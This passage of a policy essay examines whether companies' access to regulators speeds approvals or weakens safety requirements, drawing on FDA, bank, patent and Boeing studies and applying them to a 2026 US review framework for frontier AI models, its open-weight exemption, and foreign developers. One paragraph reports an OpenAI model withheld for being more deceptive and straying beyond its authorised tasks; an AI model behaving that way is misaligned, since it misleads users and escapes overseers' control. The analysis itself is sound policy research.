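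The calculation doesn't always favour the large company. Cedar may have nothing else to sell and only nine months of cash. If a long review would bankrupt it, a shorter one is worth far more to Cedar than the lost profit alone. Cedar would then gain from engaging, but would have to find $400,000 when it is short of cash. Regulators can offset some of this cost with fee waivers and help for small applicants.

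Better evidence that fixed costs matter comes from devices for which the FDA relaxed its requirements. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared established types of device that the agency deregulated with types that it did not. After deregulation, new companies entered, and the number and quality of new technologies rose, especially among smaller and less experienced firms. Severe adverse events did not increase. The larger gains among small firms suggest that approval had cost them a larger share of their sales. However, the FDA reduced the evidence it required without changing who could meet its officials, so these results concern the cost of approval as a whole, of which meetings are only a part.

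### Who got the August briefing

On 4 August 2026, White House officials briefed AI companies on the finished framework for reviewing frontier models, which they had decided not to publish. Reports disagree about who attended. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and mentioned "a variety of smaller companies". The Chinese business news service 第一财经, in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (2026), reported that more than ten American companies sent representatives. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cited a source who said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

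These accounts may be consistent. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) refers to more than one staff-level meeting, so a larger group could have come that day while a smaller one heard the details. But none of the reports names a small company that attended. In September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their conversations.

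Even the companies that officials invited got limited information. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting either, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that some people in the industry felt afterwards that officials had given little guidance, though others thought this natural for a framework that would change with the technology. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

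The established developers' main advantage is their experience with government testing, which predates the meeting. Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations that the government was already running, and Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models for such tests since 2024. Their staff know what the testers ask for, how long they take and whom to call when something goes wrong, and the testers know them too. An outsider has to decide whether to volunteer for a review it has never seen, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that such companies may stay away for that reason. Staying away would also prevent them from building a record with the testers.

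Taking part also imposes a fixed burden. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government is to keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff could lose full use of their best model for up to 30 days. That would be a nuisance for a developer with several strong models, but a developer with only one might have to stop much of its work.

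So far, though, the burden has fallen on the largest developers. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales and OpenAI had to delay a launch, while companies with weaker models released them without asking anyone. Axios reported that the framework would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. A small developer would therefore escape review until its model became good enough to compete with the leaders. It would then make its first submission without the track record and experienced team that its rivals have. The FDA studies suggest it would wait longer than they do, even if officials treated it fairly.

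Anthropic's experience complicates this prediction. It had as long a testing record as any developer but still received the harshest order. A track record may speed up an ordinary review but offer little protection once officials think they have found a danger.

Small developers have not always been excluded either. Schwartz and Palazzolo, in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, briefed the startup Reflection AI, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, on the planned executive order before the president signed it. Reflection was also due to supply AI for the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up scientific research, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A startup can evidently get officials' attention by building something they want, though not every startup has something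 the government needs.

### What smaller companies say

Smaller companies' complaints depend on whether they build frontier models or only use them, and most startups only use them. The day after the president signed the order, several founders at a New York round table sponsored by a startup lobby group worried that large companies would get new models first. Mehdi Jamei of Veris AI said, "Before the public [gets] access, we should be able to get access," according to Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* (2026).

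The founders' concern has some basis. The trusted partners get a model early for good security reasons, but some of them, such as Microsoft, also sell software that competes with startups' products. A few weeks of early use teaches a company's engineers what a new model can do, whatever the purpose of the arrangement, though nobody has estimated how much that knowledge is worth.

Trade groups worry more about what happens if a voluntary review stops being optional. The Association for Competitive Technology's *Reinforces Need for Congressional Action on Comprehensive Framework* (2026), a statement from a group that represents small technology firms, welcomed the order's promise to stay voluntary. It warned that the process could still become "de facto gatekeeping" if government buyers, critical infrastructure operators or trusted-partner channels came to expect participation. Outsiders can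 check this prediction. For example, a government contract that required bidders to use reviewed models would be evidence that it had come true.

In September a coalition of 28 organisations, including Americans for Prosperity on the right and Public Citizen on the left, asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that secrecy puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage, and that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench their models and enable regulatory capture. The signatories are mainly advocacy groups and think tanks, and the letter gives no example of a lab that has lost business or time. But the letter is right that companies that have read a rule have an advantage over those that have not, even if both would find it easy to follow.

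### Leaving open-weight models out

The framework exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Many smaller American developers release open-weight models, so the exemption may matter more to them than anything else in the framework.

There is a good case that the exemption helps developers of open models. They avoid the 30-day window, the secure storage and the negotiations, and can release a model the day it is ready, which lets them catch up while the leading companies wait for officials. There are also other reasons for the exemption. Open models did not yet match the best American closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in August. A government also cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied, as it recalled Fable, and the most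 capable open models come from Chinese companies that would not volunteer for an American review. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source saying that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

The case against starts from the same remark. If the government's good opinion is worth having, an exempt developer has no way of earning it through the review. For example, a hospital might be choosing between two models for its records department, one that officials tested for a month and an open-weight model that they never examined but that costs a third as much. The hospital's lawyers will probably prefer the tested model, even if the other is equally safe. Nolan reports that some people fear customers will drift towards "government-approved" closed models for this reason. Even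 companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

How much this matters depends on whether customers can see that a model has passed. No public certificate exists, and the framework itself is secret. The closest thing so far is Lutnick's post announcing that his office had worked to "approve Fable 5". Nolan names no customer who has turned down an open model for lack of review. The exemption certainly saves open-weight developers time and money and may lose them some business, so for now it probably helps them on balance. That would change quickly if large buyers began to ask for proof of review.

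The exemption also may not last. Officials told the companies on 4 August that they might later extend the framework to open models, according to Mitchell. A startup planning a model that takes a year to build cannot read the current rules and doesn't know which ones will apply when the model is finished.

The exemption also illustrates that large and small AI companies can share interests. Nvidia, one of the largest companies in the world, is a leading American developer of open-weight models and sells the chips that run other developers' models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in the week before the briefing, and Nvidia's staff attended the briefing itself. He may have argued for the exemption, in which case small labs benefited from a large company's access. But the only evidence for this is the timing, and there were other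 good reasons for the exemption. The case falls well short of the standard that Carpenter and Moss set for capture.

### What a measurement would need

No published study has measured whether access speeds up the release of AI models. The few known cases are Fable 5 and Mythos 5, GPT-5.6, and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which the company said in July it had made available to the government before release. All came from large companies with testing agreements, so there is no small developer to compare them with.

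To repeat the FDA studies for AI models, a researcher would need to know when each developer submitted a model, when officials cleared it, who met whom between those two dates and how many models the developer had submitted before. The government publishes none of this. The researcher would also need a list of the models that developers withdrew, weakened or never submitted, because in the drug data, leaving out applications that had not succeeded hid more than half of the large companies' advantage.

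## Does access weaken safety requirements?

Suppose the authority clears Birch's infusion pump in 60 days and Cedar's in 90. If both pumps passed the same test, Birch jumped the queue, which is unfair to Cedar but doesn't harm patients. The faster approval is laxer only if the authority demanded less, such as a shorter test or fewer safeguards, or if pumps cleared this way go on to hurt more people. A regulator can also approve products faster by hiring more staff, without reviewing each one less thoroughly. One 2003 estimate is that the FDA's approval times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 staff it added.

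That estimate comes from a review by Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. They screened 10,226 records and found only 15 studies, published between 1990 and 2025, that tested whether anything besides clinical evidence affects the FDA's drug decisions. Ten of the 15 used speed as a main outcome, so most of this research cannot show whether outside influence made the FDA less strict. Two research programmes, led by Carpenter and by Mary Olson, produced eight of the studies.

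The findings were mixed. The most consistent was that the FDA usually follows its advisory committees of outside experts. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* that when the agency departs from their advice, it is usually more cautious than they are. One well-known exception came in 2021, when the agency approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against its committee's recommendation. A congressional inquiry found that staff had collaborated inappropriately with the company.

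Forrest and colleagues explain why such cases are hard to aggregate. The FDA has no explicit criteria for weighing the evidence, so an outsider can't easily distinguish undue influence from ordinary judgment. They think this difficulty, rather than an absence of influence, probably explains the shortage of studies. That is reasonable, but the shortage isn't evidence of influence either. They also left out studies of drug withdrawals, which would measure harm more directly than approval speed does. The best measurements of laxity come from other agencies.

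### Banks and frauds

Bank regulators can take enforcement action against a bank, for example by ordering it to correct its conduct. Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, used data on all US commercial and savings banks and found that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start such an action against a bank that lobbied. For example, if they acted against 20 of every 1,000 banks that did not lobby, they would act against about 11 of every 1,000 that did.

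Lambert found that the lobbying banks were riskier and performed worse than banks that did not lobby, so their safety does not make this gap harmless. The result held up when he used instrumental variables, as Grandy and colleagues did for medical devices.

A research brief on the paper, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that the pattern fits capture better than other explanations, but that explanations based on information are hard to rule out. A bank in regular contact with its supervisors may explain a lapse and fix it before anyone opens a formal case. Supervisors may also learn from lobbyists which lapses are minor, and send their few investigators elsewhere. Lobbying banks take more risk, which is evidence against both explanations, but it is weaker evidence than it first seems because a bank can take more risk without breaking a rule.

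Delay in detecting fraud does harm because investors go on trusting false accounts. Yu and Yu (2011), in *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, studied large frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. Firms that lobbied escaped detection for 117 days longer on average, and regulators were 38 percent less likely to be the ones who caught them. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Do lobbying and campaign contributions help corporate fraudsters* (2012), the sample contained 239 fraudulent firms, which spent 77 percent more on lobbying than other firms did.

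The sample includes only frauds that somebody eventually found. If lobbying helped some firms hide a fraud permanently, the true effect is larger than the estimate. But a firm that can afford lobbyists can often also afford skilled accountants, who could delay detection without any help from officials.

Both studies concern firms already in business, and neither involves permission to sell a product. They are most relevant to AI after a model is released, when officials decide how seriously to treat a jailbreak or a late incident report.

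### Patent examiners and their next employers

Patent examiners decide applications one by one, and many later join the law firms that file them. Higher pay is a strong reason to move. After two years at the US patent office, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a former examiner with a law degree can start at a firm on up to $160,000. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

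Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who normally grants 60 of every 100 applications would grant about 68 to 71 of every 100 from a future employer. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random among the examiners in each technical unit, so examiners could not have produced this result by choosing easy applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared each examiner's treatment of different firms, which removes the effect of examiners who are generous to everyone.

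A firm might still have hired the examiners who happened to like its work. The study tested this using where each examiner went to university, which was settled before they had opened a file. Examiners who leave tend to find jobs near their old university, and they had granted more patents to firms in that area while at the patent office. Examiners who stayed showed no such pattern. The leniency was also greatest in years when firms were hiring.

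The extra patents were worse. A patent that an examiner granted to a future employer received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality, and examiners had narrowed its claims less. This study comes closer than other research on laxity to measuring the approval standard itself, because it compares similar decisions and then checks the quality of the patents granted.

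The study concerns the prospect of a job more than access, since any firm's lawyers can write to an examiner. Citations measure how useful an invention proves, and a weak patent doesn't injure anyone as a faulty medical pump can injure a patient. Tabakovic and Wollmann also caution against concluding that officials should face limits on later employment, because the hope of a good job may attract talented examiners and make them work harder. Earlier research on bank examiners mostly found no sign that job prospects led to capture. Law firms that defend companies against the US securities regulator have tended to hire its harsher prosecutors, which suggests that a reviewer can impress a future employer by being tough.

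AI testers who hope to work for a developer would have a similar incentive. But the patent study depended on a million similar decisions, and the government has made only a handful about AI models.

### The Menaflex knee implant

Menaflex was a mesh of cow collagen that surgeons placed in the knee to support a torn meniscus, the pad of cartilage that cushions the joint. Its maker, ReGen Biologics of New Jersey, wanted the FDA to clear it through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show only that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Full approval requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective. The fullest account of what followed is the FDA's *Review of the ReGen Menaflex* (2009), for which the agency's investigators interviewed 22 current and former employees.

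| Submission | Use ReGen proposed | FDA decision | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | Repairing soft tissue, including the meniscus | Rejected, July 2006 | No similar mesh was on sale for this use |
| After November 2006 | Similar, reworded | Rejected, August 2007 | Higher risk and uncertain benefit |
| July 2008 | Chronic injuries only | Cleared in December 2008, for recent injuries as well | An outside panel thought it about as safe and effective as existing meshes |

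In ReGen's randomised trial, patients who got the implant did no better on pain or knee function than patients who had the usual operation. After the second rejection, members of Congress began to call the FDA. The head of the FDA's legislative office told the investigators it was the most extreme pressure from Congress he had seen. The commissioner met ReGen for 90 minutes and took a close interest in the case from then on.

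The review team recommended rejection a third time. The head of the device centre then convened the outside panel, and the commissioner had it meet in about half the usual time. Nobody investigated ReGen's complaint that the reviewers were biased, but the centre's head barred them from speaking at the meeting. After the panel met, every member of the review team still recommended rejection, as had a separate group of FDA scientists. The official in charge of device evaluation had also opposed clearance in September, but she changed her mind in December and later described a sense that the commissioner wanted an outcome in ReGen's favour.

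The agency's requirements clearly became less strict. In 2007 it demanded a benefit that the trial had not shown, and in 2008 it cleared the device for the same patients without finding one. The cause is less clear, because the agency's own lawyers had meanwhile advised, as ReGen had argued for years, that the law did not allow it to require a clinical benefit on this route. If the lawyers were right, the reviewers had been too strict, and the company's access to the agency's leaders only got it the legal standard it was entitled to. The head of the centre denied that anyone had coerced him, and no reviewer reported being asked to change a recommendation.

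The FDA investigators could not settle the question. The memos in favour of clearance relied on the panel and did not answer the reviewers' objections, and the head of the centre dated his memo two days after the clearance letter. The thin record also affected other products, because a cleared device can serve as the comparison for the next one, and another company had already cited Menaflex in its application.

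A new team re-examined the device, and a second panel found it generally safe but doubted how well it worked. In October 2010 the FDA announced that it should not have cleared the device (Faegre Drinker, *CDRH "Knees" ReGen by Rescinding Its 510(k)*, 2010). The formal order in March 2011 forced the implant off the market, and ReGen went bankrupt. The D.C. Circuit (2014), a federal appeals court, ruled that the withdrawal was unlawful because the agency had skipped the public notice and comment that the statute required. The court thought the original review "perhaps imperfect" but saw no misconduct.

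ReGen plainly sought the change and got it. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture also requires that the company's pressure caused the change and that the change harmed the public, and both remain open questions. The second panel's doubts suggest that any harm came mostly from patients having an operation that did them little good.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in March 2017. Flight-control software called MCAS contributed to both accidents.

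The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. This makes sense when a company's engineers know the aircraft better than any official could. It also gives the company deeper access than a meeting would, because its staff carry out part of the government's review.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, blames the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency and on the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". The staff attribute the poor oversight to regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the plane's certification complied with the rules, and the staff treat this as proof that the rules were defective.

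The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. FAA guidance did not deal properly with new technology in an existing aircraft model, and there were gaps in communication. The arrangement also failed to ensure that Boeing employees doing the FAA's work were independent enough.

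The Boeing case is a serious problem for the view that access helps regulators because firms supply facts. The FAA had extensive contact with Boeing and still misunderstood the software that mattered most. A regulator that depends on a company for information can miss whatever the company's staff overlook, misjudge or hold back.

The 737 MAX case is weaker evidence that Boeing captured the FAA, since some of what the inspector general described looks more like outdated guidance and overstretched engineers. The most direct finding of influence is in a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, from an inquiry that began with whistleblowers. It concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. But those tests were part of the plane's recertification after the crashes, so they cannot explain the original approval.

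A single disaster is also weak evidence of how often delegation fails. The inspector general noted that the FAA had historically kept an excellent safety record. A researcher testing whether delegation makes aircraft less safe would have to compare aircraft on which the FAA delegated different shares of the work, and account for the agency's tendency to delegate what it considers routine.

### How strict is the review of AI models?

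Nobody can yet compare the harm done by AI models that officials reviewed with the harm done by models they did not. Any judgment has to rest on what officials demanded, and the evidence on that is mixed.

On paper, the safety requirements demand very little. Under the June order, a developer could in principle hand over a dangerous model, receive unfavorable findings and still release it on schedule. The unpublished framework reportedly does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

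Undefined terms make a review unpredictable, but not necessarily lax. An official who wants to let a model through can decide that it isn't state-of-the-art, and one who wants to stop it can find a national security risk in almost any capable system. The outcome depends on the official, and a company with good access has more chance to argue its case.

The September accord sets no penalties, and each company hires its own auditor. The FAA's arrangement with Boeing had a similar weakness, although the FAA could at least refuse to certify an aircraft.

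The exemption for open-weight models would let a developer release an open model as good at hacking as Mythos without any government test. But the exemption isn't good evidence that access weakened the rules, because officials also had practical reasons for it.

The events of June are strong evidence against the claim that access weakens safety requirements. If access reliably led to leniency, Anthropic and OpenAI, with their long record of government testing, should have been among the last to face restrictions. Regulatory capture is also hard to reconcile with the industry's mood at the end of that month, when PYMNTS reported that the administration's plan for vetting models had some in the industry "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation".

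But harsh treatment does not always improve safety. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was trivial, the government imposed a heavy cost and prevented little harm. If officials had better evidence than they shared with the company, the order may have been a sound precaution. Outsiders can measure the order's cost to Anthropic but not yet its effect on safety.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is also sometimes counted as evidence of strictness. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) attributes the decision to the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within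 its authorised tasks.

OpenAI gave up a major release because the model failed the company's own standard. That is good evidence that its tests can stop a product, but it shows little about the government's requirements. The review in the June order starts from hacking ability, so it might not have covered these faults. Fear of officials may have made OpenAI more careful after its experience in June, but a company also has commercial reasons not to sell a model that deceives its customers.

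### Did the terms soften during the talks?

If access weakens requirements, they should get weaker between the first demand and the final deal. There is some sign of this in the June order. Talk in the spring of an "FDA for AI" implied a power to refuse approval, but the text Trump signed was voluntary. However, remarks to the press are weaker evidence than a draft, and some officials may have wanted an FDA for AI when the White House had never agreed to one. A fair comparison would need the text that was ready on 21 May.

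The framework is even harder to judge, because outsiders cannot compare it with anything while the final version stays secret. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that on 2 July the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies, so the companies had a chance to influence the terms. Yet the largest developers reportedly had not seen the framework's details before the briefing on 4 August, so they probably did not draft it line by line.

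The clearest change came in the talks over Fable, when the government dropped its ban on foreign users in return for security commitments. The government may have given in to pressure from a large company. It is equally possible that officials replaced a blunt restriction with a precise one once they understood the problem, as happens in a good review.

Testers could help to separate these explanations by trying the June jailbreak on the version of Fable that returned on 1 July. If the jailbreak no longer works, the talks probably produced a safeguard to replace the ban. If it still works, officials either settled for less than they had first thought necessary or came to agree with Anthropic that the jailbreak was never serious. Deciding between those two would require the evidence behind the 12 June letter and the commitments that ended the ban, and the government has published neither.

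## Are foreign developers shut out?

The ban that officials lifted in the Fable talks had cut off an American company's foreign customers. A foreign company seeking clearance for its own product faces a different problem. US law limits its dealings with the officials who decide.

Foreign nationals and companies may not give money to American election campaigns. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who lobby for foreign interests to register with the Justice Department, though lobbyists for a private company can usually file the standard lobbying disclosure instead. Foreign companies also tend to employ fewer Americans, so fewer members of Congress have a reason to call an agency on their behalf. Large foreign companies can overcome some of these disadvantages. For instance, American employees of their US subsidiaries may pool their own money in a political action committee.

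Security clearance requirements are harder for foreign developers to overcome, and they matter more for AI than for drugs. The United States gives clearances almost exclusively to its own citizens, and Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified test to decide which models need review. If a model from a Paris laboratory reached the threshold, officials normally could not tell its engineers what the model had done to reach it.

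The limits on money make it harder for foreign developers to trade favours with officials, and the clearance rule makes it harder for them to give officials information. If favours drive approvals, foreign companies should wait longer than similar American ones. Drug approvals offer a way to check this.

### Foreign drug companies did not wait longer

Mary Olson's 1997 study of drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 1992 found that foreign companies got faster approvals on average. Carpenter and colleagues repeated the comparison on their larger sample of drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000. About 39 percent of the companies whose home country they could identify had foreign headquarters. The table converts their estimates into percentages. Every row also adjusts for company size, past submissions, mergers, rare-disease status and how many drugs for the disease were already on sale.

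| Further adjustments | Foreign companies' expected wait | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% shorter | Unlikely |
| Type of disease | 18% shorter | Unlikely |
| Type of disease, company age | 14% shorter | Possibly |
| Type of disease, company age, party control, FDA staffing | 9% shorter | Easily |
| Severity and prevalence of the disease, company age, FDA staffing (smaller sample) | 7% shorter | Easily |

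The foreign advantage shrinks as the model includes more variables, and in the last two rows it is too small to distinguish from zero. Carpenter and colleagues estimate it at two months per drug on average, although one of their models with the most variables gives about three and a half. Foreign companies do not wait longer in any version. The researchers call this inconsistent with capture theory, which predicts that domestic companies will do better, or at least no worse.

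It is less clear why foreign companies might win approval faster. Olson suspected that their drugs were better, but did not test this. A company may bring only its strongest drugs to a distant market, so its weaker ones would never enter the data. Carpenter and colleagues also point out that the FDA may take cues from other regulators, such as Britain's. A European company's drug may already have been on sale at home for a year, which would give American reviewers some evidence to work from.

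The sample also leaves out foreign companies that expected a hard time and never applied. Those that did apply to the FDA, under public application rules, suffered no measurable penalty for having less political weight. The framework for AI models has no such public rules.

### The American framework so far

No report names a non-American developer that was briefed on the 2026 framework or has joined it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. The companies named in accounts of the briefing before the June order were also American. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that all six signers of the September accord were American too.

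These lists are incomplete, so a foreign company could have attended without being reported, but the framework's scope makes this unlikely. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework asks companies to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities.

Being left out does foreign developers little harm at first, because they can release a model in the United States without the 30-day window while their American rivals wait. Ramkumar reports that American executives think skipping the review would be risky because someone might find a safety problem afterwards. A foreign developer outside the scheme faces less of that risk, though officials could still act against it in other ways.

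Chinese developers may even gain from the exemption for open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could give Chinese companies a boost that the administration probably did not want. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

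The administration has considered other tools for dealing with Chinese models. One was the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Another was an official notice discouraging the models' use. In 2025 officials also weighed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

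A European developer with a strong closed model can sell it in the United States, but if American hospitals or agencies began to ask for reviewed models, the developer would have no known way to get a review. An American start-up in the same position could at least ask its senator to contact the White House.

### Britain's testers and foreign customers

The American process has had a clearer effect on foreign governments and customers than on foreign developers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, helped test Fable before its June launch. In September, Anthropic withheld a new model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

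Politico reported a likely reason on 24 September. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models. The official added that the companies had to wait "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

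That last claim is hard to reconcile with the testing of Fable, which the British institute tested alongside the US government. Officials may always have wanted to go first but not enforced that preference, or the policy may date from the summer. No published text shows which explanation is correct.

The security argument has some force. A model that can break into American power companies is most dangerous in the weeks before those companies repair their systems, and every extra organisation that holds it is another place it could be stolen from. But the British institute belongs to a close ally and has long experience of such tests. Excluding it removes testers who might find a fault that the Americans miss.

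On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried the Reuters account, describes this as a softer stance on international safety work. Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations two days before Politico's story, but no report gives a reason for the reversal.

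Foreign customers have seen similar changes over the past year. The clearest example is Anthropic's Mythos models, which the company sells only to selected organisations.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the newest Mythos model |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The group testing Mythos Preview grew by about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries |
| 26 June | Officials cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and institutions |
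| September | Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations |
| Late November | Mythos 5.2 was available to organisations that passed Anthropic's vetting, with no stated limit by nationality |

The June figure comes from The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026), and the November position comes from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic said in September that it was working with the government to admit more international partners, so the limit was probably not the company's own preference. The November notice may mean that officials relaxed the limit, or it may leave out a restriction that Anthropic applies case by case.

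Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the June cut-off strengthened foreign governments' wish for AI they control. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios for *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that strategic partners should have a part in the process instead of having controls imposed on them. Such controls also affect foreign developers. A software company in Abu Dhabi or Lyon that builds its products on American models falls behind if its American competitors get the new version three months earlier.

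### Lack of access or stated policy?

People use "shut out" for two situations that need different remedies. Suppose a Danish company, Dogwood, makes an infusion pump as good as Birch's. If a published rule bars foreign pumps on security grounds, Dogwood is excluded by policy. It can read the rule, argue that the danger isn't real, or ask the Danish government to complain. If no rule mentions foreigners but officials settle the terms in meetings that Dogwood never hears about, it is excluded because it lacks access, and perhaps nobody decided to exclude it. Publishing the terms would help Dogwood only in the second situation.

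American telecoms regulation excludes some foreign companies by policy. Makers of radio equipment need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission before they can sell it. Since November 2022 the commission has refused to authorise new equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE on national security grounds, and it publishes the list of companies concerned. Critics can dispute its reasons, but the refusal does not depend on how good a company's lobbying contacts are.

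The AI cases are less clear. The request about British testers was a security policy in substance, since it applied to a named foreign body for a stated reason. But the public learned of both the request and its withdrawal from leaks. The framework apparently covers only American models, which may also be a deliberate policy, but a foreign developer cannot tell because officials have not published it. Mitchell found it unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner. A secret policy also works partly as an access barrier, because outsiders have to learn about it from someone who knows.

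### China's filing system

China requires clearance before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, and it publishes much more of the procedure than the United States does. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech, runs the system under rules that took effect in August 2023. A company goes through these steps:

1. It works out whether the rules apply. They cover services for the public in mainland China that could influence opinion, which in practice means nearly every chatbot. Tools that a company uses only internally are exempt.
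2. It tests the model against a technical standard issued in 2024. Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. They put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.
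3. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. Provincial officials check the file, question the model themselves and pass the case to the national office.
5. The national office adds the service to a public list and gives it a filing number, which the company must display.

A company that builds an app on a model already on the list can use a shorter local procedure. The list held 302 services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. By then, local offices had also registered over 400 apps.

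The published thresholds do not remove the need for contact. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that a Hangzhou company had failed its first attempt at approval without a clear reason. Its staff asked people at other companies what had gone wrong, adjusted the model by guesswork and passed on the second try, after months. A foreign applicant without such contacts would have found this harder.

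At the end of 2025 the list did not include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and no other foreign-built model had been widely reported as approved. This doesn't prove that the CAC had rejected any. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers' access in July 2024. American companies have their own reasons not to apply, including the prospect of having to censor answers, and their government would probably object if they did.

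Apple wanted to offer Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in mainland China. The features launched in the United States in October 2024 and can pass a user's questions to ChatGPT. The Chinese technical standard requires companies that build on someone else's model to use one that the CAC has on file, so Apple needed a Chinese partner. In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies without one would face a long and difficult process. Apple talked to Baidu and considered several others. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, announced that Apple had chosen his company, and The Information reported that the two had submitted their features to the CAC. At the end of 2025, Apple still had not launched them in mainland China.

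Poor access to officials is an unlikely explanation. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, visited China repeatedly and met ministers, meetings that few Chinese start-ups could arrange. The CAC also does not block every foreign brand. Samsung, which is South Korean, sold its Galaxy S24 phone in China from early 2024 with AI features that ran on Baidu's model.

Two explanations for Apple's wait remain plausible. Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to keep its own models on the phone and use Alibaba's software to filter their output. If so, the CAC had to judge a foreign-built model, which Samsung's arrangement had avoided. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, blamed the trade dispute between China and the United States. In that case, Apple could not have won approval through engineering or lobbying.

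### Foreign developers in the European Union

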